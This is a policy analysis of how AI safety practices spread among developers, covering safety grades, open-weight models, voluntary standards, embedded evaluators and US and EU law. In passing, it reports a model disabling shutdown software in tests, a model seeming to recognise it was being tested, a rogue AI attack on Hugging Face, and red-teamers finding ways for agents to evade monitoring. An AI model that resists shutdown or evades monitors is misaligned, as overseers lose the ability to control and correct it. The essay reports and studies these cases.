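The simplest way to measure how safety techniques spread is to count published documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. This total gives vague and detailed frameworks equal weight, and it doesn't show whether companies follow them.

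The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, also asks experts to judge quality. For its summer 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3. The 37 indicators range from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas. Risk assessment covers testing of current models, and existential safety covers plans, research and internal monitoring meant to keep much more powerful AI under control.

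| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The three leaders are well ahead of most of the rest, and the companies with failing grades come from the United States, China and Europe, so the difference isn't simply between countries. Grades are lowest for existential safety, the area closest to misalignment. This is consistent with developers adopting safeguards against misuse more readily than safeguards against losing control, but the reviewers also apply a demanding standard that perhaps nobody yet knows how to meet.

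These grades are a poor guide to which companies use which techniques. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The evidence is mostly public, so a company that monitors its internal models carefully but never mentions it may get the same grade as one that doesn't monitor them. The institute can't verify most of what companies report, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Z.ai and Alibaba scored above zero for frameworks without having published any; the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

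The index also omits some important developers. One is Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the most capable open-weight model by December.

### Adoption in China

Chinese developers disclose very little about their safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of them, and just nine of those had a result by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

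That count probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. It covers an average of 95 releases per company, so it must include many minor versions. A company that tested its main model thoroughly but published nothing about 20 small variants would do badly. Companies may also test in private, but then other developers can't learn from the results and customers can't use them to compare products.

Some safety testing in China does not publicly identify the companies whose models do badly. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. CAICT, a state research academy, invites companies to register for safety tests but mostly publishes the results without company names, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymous results may encourage companies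 to take part, but they also remove any pressure on those that score badly.

In October 2026, the Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public service that customers use. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and dangerous tools, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

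The improvement suggests that DeepSeek is doing more safety work than its F grade from the Future of Life Institute might imply, but the 39% figure shows that the work doesn't yet cover ordinary situations where nobody thinks to give the instruction. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its everyday behaviour could be worse.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, tests models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere. The essay *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduces its monitoring platform, which covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. An August update reported that Concordia AI's risk indices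 had risen severalfold. The indices can rise even when companies keep the same safeguards, because models become more dangerous as their abilities grow.

The newsletter has also reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Moonshot took measures to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks, all of which resemble practices in the United States. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, however, so the papers are better evidence that people in China know about safety techniques than that companies use them.

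### How protection disappears after adoption

A model can also lose the safety protections its developer built in when another developer changes it. One common change is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from a stronger one. In 2025, DeepSeek trained models from Alibaba and Meta on reasoning generated by its own R1 model.

The distilled models were better at reasoning but generally less safe. For example, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B produced harmful content 7.9% of the time when the request included some simple encouragement. DeepSeek's distilled version did so 58.6% of the time, so distillation had removed much of the benefit of Meta's safeguard.

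The likely reason is that worked solutions contain few refusals, so a model trained on them gets a lot of practice completing tasks and very little declining them. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in s1.1-32B. Huawei's researchers compared ordinary and reasoning versions of the same models. The reasoning versions were usually easier to manipulate through the user's request, although thinking at length sometimes helped them recover after a harmful start.

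These comparisons can't separate the effect of distillation from other differences in training, and they don't show that the loss is inevitable. The researchers recommend treating safety as an explicit goal at every stage of training. For instance, a developer that distils a model could include safety examples in the training data, but it would have to know about the problem and accept the alignment tax a second time.

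Users who have a model's parameters can also deliberately remove its safeguards. Yoon and colleagues did this for research, but somebody who wanted help with a crime could do the same. The developer can't recall copies of the parameters that other people already have.

Classifiers are even easier to remove, because they are separate programs that anyone who downloads the main model can leave out. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers could add its own classifiers, but these wouldn't affect people who run the model on their own machines. Developers of open-weight models need safeguards that are hard to undo. For example, they could leave dangerous biological information out of the training data, so that a user would have to find it and train the model on it. It is much less clear what they could leave out to prevent misalignment.

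### How far open-weight models trail

Users can modify open-weight models, so the gap between these and closed models indicates how soon a new ability may become available without safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

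Other estimates are a little longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of task that models could complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October, reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These figures exclude unreleased models, and a model can match another's benchmark scores without being as useful in practice. Still, the estimates all suggest that outsiders have months rather than years to prepare for an ability after it appears in a closed model.

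### What happens while a technique spreads

Slow adoption matters more when AI improves quickly. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can do, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a safety technique takes 12 months to spread, that length grows by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. At the same rate, a year later they would manage 270-hour tasks, which is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A technique that relied on a person checking the AI's work at the end of each day might suit the earlier models but be useless for the later ones.

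Developers that trail the leader have more time. The table shows the length of the tasks their models could do when a technique reached them, as a multiple of the length the leading model could do when its developer published the technique.

| Time to spread | Developer level with the leader | Developer 3 months behind | Developer 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
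| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 10 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 24 months | 102 | 57 | 32 |

When the figure is 1 or less, the follower adopts the technique before its own models surpass the one the inventor tested it on. If Moonshot stayed as far behind as Raschka estimated, it would have to adopt a technique within about three months to achieve this. Adoption has often been slower. OpenAI published its safety framework three months after Anthropic, but Meta took 17 months, and OpenAI released a safeguard similar to Anthropic's classifiers about six months after Anthropic's paper on them.

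The factor of ten depends on the rate of progress. Mozilla's analysis used a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which would give about 4.5-fold growth in a year. Being able to do longer tasks also doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous, and some safety techniques stay effective longer than others. A filter for instructions on making nerve agents may work just as well on a model that can work for weeks, while a method of judging whether that model's work is honest may not.

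### Whether to publish safety methods

Publication makes a safety technique easier for other developers to learn about and implement. The main worry about publication is that some safety methods also make AI more capable. RLHF is the usual example, because it helped turn language models into products that attracted enormous investment.

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well for the products of the time, so the industry would have advanced without RLHF. He also thought that holding such methods back would have led people to underestimate what their models could do and made later progress more abrupt. Both claims are plausible, but they are counterfactual, and Christiano was judging his own work.

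Whether publication helps depends largely on how other developers use the method. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, each has a 5% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and one invents a technique that cuts its own risk to 0.1%. If it keeps the technique secret, the total yearly risk across the group is 37%. If it publishes, developers that adopt the technique for safety also cut their risk to 0.1%, but the others use parts of it to build more capable models, which doubles their risk to 10%. The total then falls to 28% if six of the other nine adopt it for safety, but rises to 52% if only two do. Publication reduces the total risk in this example only if at least five of the nine adopt it for safety.

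Sharing classifiers is less of a problem, because a filter that detects weapons instructions does little to improve a model's capabilities. Publishing the details might help people evade the filter, but a developer can explain the design and keep the filter's exact rules and training examples private. Developers can also publish tests, as OpenAI did for monitorability. A rival could use those tests to discover that its models' reasoning was uninformative, but it wouldn't learn from them how to build a stronger model.

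Secrecy is probably least effective for methods that make AI more useful, because rivals have a commercial reason to look for them and may find them within months. Publishing a safeguard with a high alignment tax is less likely to speed up the race, but rivals can still decide not to adopt it.

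## Voluntary standards, outside evaluators and agreements between companies

A shared voluntary standard can make developers more willing to accept an alignment tax. The standard specifies the precaution, so outsiders can check who takes it and each company has some assurance that its competitors bear the tax too. How well this works depends on how precise the standard is, who checks compliance, and what a company loses by ignoring it.

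### Conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on responsible development. The table applies them to the five firms. A safety technique costs each firm 10, and each firm that skips it adds 4 to everyone's expected loss.

| Condition | Meaning | In the example of the five firms |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm expects the others to cooperate | Each thinks the other four will probably adopt the technique |
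| Shared upside | Cooperating together is worth a lot | Each loses only 10 if all adopt |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone does little damage | A lone adopter loses 26, which is 6 more than if it had skipped too |
| Low advantage | Exploiting the others gains little | A lone non-adopter loses 4, which is 6 less than if it had adopted |
| Shared downside | Everyone suffers if nobody cooperates | Each loses 20 if all skip |

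Trust alone isn't enough, because a firm in this example saves 6 by skipping the technique even if it is sure the others will adopt it. But if a standard makes it obvious which firms have adopted the technique, a firm that skips it while the other four comply might lose customers worth 8, which would raise its loss from 4 to 12. If nobody complies, customers have no better firm to switch to, and each firm still loses 20.

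Trust now makes a difference. Suppose a firm thinks there is a probability p that all four of the others will comply, and that otherwise none will. It does better by complying if

10p + 26(1 − p) < 12p + 20(1 − p), or equivalently p > 0.75.

The threshold for adopting the technique is 75% confidence that rivals will comply, so a firm will skip it at 60% confidence and adopt it at 90%. Reducing the potential loss also lowers the threshold. If a firm could drop out early when it found that the others weren't complying, and so lost 23 instead of 26, the threshold would fall to 60%.

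A standard can therefore raise trust through inspection and make cheating less profitable through publicity. It has less effect on how much companies all gain if they cooperate or all lose if they don't, since that depends mostly on how dangerous the technology is. But companies can misjudge these stakes, and Askell and colleagues thought it would help to correct people who ignore safety risks, who care only about gains relative to their rivals, or who believe that companies' interests conflict more than they do.

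### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow frontier development as a whole. They wanted society to have the option of slowing development to gain time, but did not ask anyone to start doing so.

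John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Five firms might all privately prefer to be careful but race anyway, because each thinks the others don't. A public list of names can correct that mistake. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

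The statement probably raised trust a little, but it barely changed the other conditions. It named no precaution that a company could adopt, and an employee's signature doesn't commit the employer to anything.

By September, the chief executives were saying similar things. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours of his call for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies still saw a prisoner's dilemma, and none wanted to slow down without some assurance that the others wouldn't take advantage. AI stocks fell that week, and Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had a lot to lose by being the only careful company.

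### A standards body for AI

In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made a more concrete proposal for a US-led body, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), that would test frontier models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) summarises a CNN report that, by mid-September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Those talks had begun before Amodei's essay.

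FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes those that break the rules. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. Without a new law, an AI body could copy FINRA's inspectors and rulebook but not its threat of expulsion, because a developer that left would be free to keep selling its models.

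Even so, such a body could do things that no company can do alone. It could run the same tests on every member's models so that customers could compare them, which they can't do with today's biological-weapons filters. It could also keep some test questions secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Both measures would make it harder for a developer to gain an advantage by appearing safe without being safe.

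Elon Musk suggested that rivals test one another's models before release, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" as participants. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version of this in 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. Testing before release would also give competitors an early look at a company's next product.

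Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She mentioned agreed measurements, a way to tell the right people about failed tests, and a requirement to fix the faults. She warned that without these, testing could become a checkbox exercise. In the example of the five firms, the lone non-adopter's loss stays at 4 if nobody acts on a test.

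### Embedded evaluators

Tests before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside an internal experiment. To cover this earlier stage, Amodei proposed in his September plan that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them.

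Embedded evaluators could make promises between companies much easier to enforce. In the earlier example of firms that expected to compete for a year, a firm gained by secretly breaking its promise only if the others took more than seven and a half months to notice. An embedded evaluator would probably notice sooner, but must be free to tell people outside the company what they find. An evaluator who reports only to the company's managers might make that company safer, but would give its rivals no more reason to trust it.

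Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Within days, OpenAI also backed a proposed US law that would require embedded evaluators. At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord, which includes a weaker promise of outside assessment.

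In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* gave some evidence of what deep access can achieve. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The project was much more limited than the permanent presence Amodei described, but the researchers found a gap that an inspection of finished products would probably have missed.

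In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators would stay independent. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but asks who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the staff beside them would apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that the money to match staff salaries would come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

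Amodei had cited banking, where official supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replied that the government requires those supervisors and backs the requirement with large fines. He also quoted the blogger SE Gyges, who argued that METR has too few staff and isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

METR's work at OpenAI partly answers this, since METR's researchers published findings that embarrassed the company. Companies could also reduce the conflict of interest by paying into a common fund that hires the evaluators, and by agreeing not to recruit evaluators for a year or two after they leave. The point about authority is harder to answer. A company that made its commitment unilaterally can also withdraw it, and is most likely to want to when the evaluators have found something serious. Customers and competitors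 would see the withdrawal and might be alarmed, but they wouldn't know what the evaluators had seen.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Donald Trump and six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and then sets out four layers of controls and audits.

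1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
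4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

The first layer is broader than many earlier promises because it mentions alignment and applies during training. The third is narrower than it sounds because the auditor checks whether controls operate as intended, not whether they are good enough. A company that reads all of its agents' activity and one that reads a random 1% can both pass if their systems work as designed.

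The accord also sets no minimum for the auditor's access. One company could give a team of auditors a permanent office, while another could hire a consultant for a week. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the results, so its rivals might never learn how much access its auditor had. This limits how much the accord can raise trust, which is the condition a shared standard can improve most.

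The accord does even less to reduce the advantage of cheating. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord could become much more useful if those meetings produce precise rules.

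The people involved disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei called the pact only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Moonshot, DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers didn't sign, so the pact wouldn't cover several of the strongest open-weight models even if every signatory complied fully.

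### The Frontier Model Forum and technical standards

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum funds safety research and publishes reports on how developers test for dangerous capabilities and write safety frameworks. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities.

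Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum mostly helps with the early steps of adoption, when developers hear about a technique and learn how to use it. If Google discovers a new way to get around a classifier and shares it, OpenAI can fix its own classifier before criminals find the same method. Sharing such warnings requires little trust, because each member benefits from a warning even if the others ignore theirs. The Forum has much less influence over a member that understands a safeguard but doesn't want to pay for it.

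Formal technical standards concentrate on how a company manages risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements in areas including assigning responsibility, assessing risks, keeping records and correcting faults, and an auditor can certify that a company complies. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the same year, gives voluntary guidance on similar matters. Neither prescribes a particular alignment technique, and neither do the Forum's reports or the White House Accord.

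There are good reasons for standards not to require a particular alignment technique. Nobody has one that would reliably align much more capable systems. An international standard often takes about three years to write, and at the rate of progress METR reported in November, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in that period. A required technique could therefore be obsolete before the final vote on the standard. If every developer used the same technique, a hidden flaw in it could also affect them all at once.

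A company can keep excellent records and still have a misaligned model. A standard could instead require a result, such as a developer's monitoring catching at least 90% of the sabotage attempts that testers secretly plant among its agents' work. Developers could then use different techniques and compete to find the cheapest one that passed, and rivals could compare the results. A good test would be hard to write, because a model that recognises planted sabotage as a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

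### When cooperation breaks competition law

Companies that agree on safety measures may also be agreeing not to compete. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn "naked restraints" such as price-fixing. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. The table gives a rough idea of the antitrust risk for different kinds of safety cooperation.

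| What companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety test that each company is free to use | Low |
| Warn one another about an attack or a flaw in a safeguard | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Write a voluntary technical standard together | Usually low, if the process is open and the standard no broader than safety requires |
| Tell one another when they plan to release new models | Higher, because it helps them avoid competing |
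| Agree to delay releases or limit research | High |
| Agree not to deal with a company that rejects the standard | High |

Coordination on the pace of AI falls near the bottom of the table, and a good motive may not protect it under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

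Courts have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and the companies settled. If the accusation was right, the agreement slowed the adoption of a safety technology. AI developers could also slow adoption by setting a weak standard together and discouraging anyone from exceeding it.

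Researchers and lawyers disagree about how much this legal risk matters in practice. An article in Just Security calls antitrust fears a central reason AI developers don't collaborate to reduce security risks or give themselves enough time to check new models, though it acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also matter. But Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), described the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse".

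Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the government. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the company's plan. One contributor warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Such an organisation would suit shared tests and evaluators, but an agreement to limit the speed of research would still carry antitrust risk.

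### The Banks–Schiff bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would create a narrow antitrust exemption. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), companies could share information and assistance on specified AI security risks, such as foreign adversaries stealing, distilling or weaponising American models. Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and prove that they qualified for the exemption.

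The bill would also cover some joint delays. According to PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the bill as introduced, these are "limited delays or restrictions" to address defined security risks, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or made those risks worse. An earlier proposal by Representative Bob Latta, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, also mentioned coordinating delays. The sponsors have emphasised foreign espionage and misuse, so companies that wanted to delay a model over possible misalignment would have to show that this was a covered security risk.

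The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* was introduced in the Senate (AIP, 2026). Senators also tried to pass an antitrust exemption through the annual defence bill. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year. Neither the Act nor the exemption appears to have become law by early December.

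Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addressed AI safety. That is true of most precautions, because a company can admit evaluators, monitor its agents, publish its tests or postpone its own model without a competitor's agreement. An exemption matters when a precaution is so burdensome that a company will take it only if its rivals promise to do the same, as with a joint limit on the pace of research.

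### The record of earlier promises

More broadly, Karpf objects to the industry policing itself at all. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants others to do, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. The record of earlier promises partly supports him, but it is more mixed than he suggests.

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing and protection against the theft of their models, and others joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that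 they didn't describe, but a promise does little to reassure rivals if outsiders can't check it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Several did, and defenders of voluntary commitments can fairly argue that the spread of these frameworks changed industry norms. But some companies have since weakened theirs, so the promise was more effective at getting frameworks published than at keeping them strong.

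Voluntary standards have had mixed results in other industries. American chemical companies launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that the programme's members reduced their pollution more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties, so a company with a poor record could join to improve its reputation.

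American nuclear operators did better after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded an institute that inspects every plant, grades it and shows the operators' chief executives how their rivals performed. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums, and the institute can turn to a government regulator that has the power to shut the plant down. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with improving safety. The operators knew that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, a condition Askell and colleagues call shared downside.

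AI companies have some of the same motive, since a disaster at one of them could turn the public and governments against them all. Embedded evaluators and a common set of tests could also give them something like the nuclear institute's inspections and grades. But the White House Accord has no equivalent of the higher premiums or the regulator, and a company that found the evaluators inconvenient could still remove them.

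## Laws that put the same cost on every developer

A company that joins a voluntary standard can leave when a safeguard becomes inconvenient. A law can require the company and its competitors to use the safeguard. If every developer has to pay for it, none can skip it to charge less or release sooner, and all can pass part of the cost on to customers.

Such a law works only if regulators detect breaches and the expected penalty exceeds the saving. Each of the five firms saves 6 by skipping the technique, so a fine just above 6 is enough if the regulator catches every breach. If it catches one in four, the fine has to exceed 24. A smaller fine can still help when firms would comply if they trusted their rivals to do the same, because the law gives each firm a reason for that trust.

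### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add other models. The rules apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based and however small its revenue.

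The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then examines each model for four dangers: help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sends a report to the Commission's AI Office before release, usually brings in outside evaluators, and reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter,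 and Meta refused to sign. The initial list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Companies that didn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers for breaking them began a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's better-known 7% cap is for banned uses of AI, such as social scoring. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As of December 2026, the Commission has been able to issue fines for four months, so there is little evidence of how strictly it will enforce the duties.

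### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm DWT (2025). The text of the law, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, which are those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including the revenue of their affiliates. A large developer must:

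- publish a safety framework, and follow it
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model, and state how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
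- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also bans materially false statements about such risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a fine, which can't exceed $1 million per violation.

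SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that gap a mistake (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The gap seems to come from the law's definitions. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

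California has pursued OpenAI anyway. In September its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in a formal investigation into the attack (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). If the suit succeeds, the threat of similar cases could influence developers more than SB 53's fines do.

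### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that dropped this ban and made the rest similar to SB 53.

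The amended Act covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue whose models pass the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

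Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The state laws are similar, which makes it easier for a company to comply with all of them but also means they may share weaknesses. California is the first state to find out how well this kind of law works. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and around the world.

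### Duties to publish and duties to protect

None of these laws requires a particular safety technique, such as classifiers or monitoring of a model's reasoning. The state laws mainly require developers to assess risks, publish plans and report failures. The EU also requires them to reduce systemic risks, but lets them choose how. Its Code only gives examples, such as filtering training data and monitoring what a model writes.

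SB 53 can still hold a developer to a technique it has chosen. Suppose a large developer's framework promises to run classifiers on every model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company quietly switches them off to save money, the attorney general can sue it for breaking its framework. The company can drop the promise openly, but it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. This partly answers Amodei's worry that nothing required companies to keep using classifiers.

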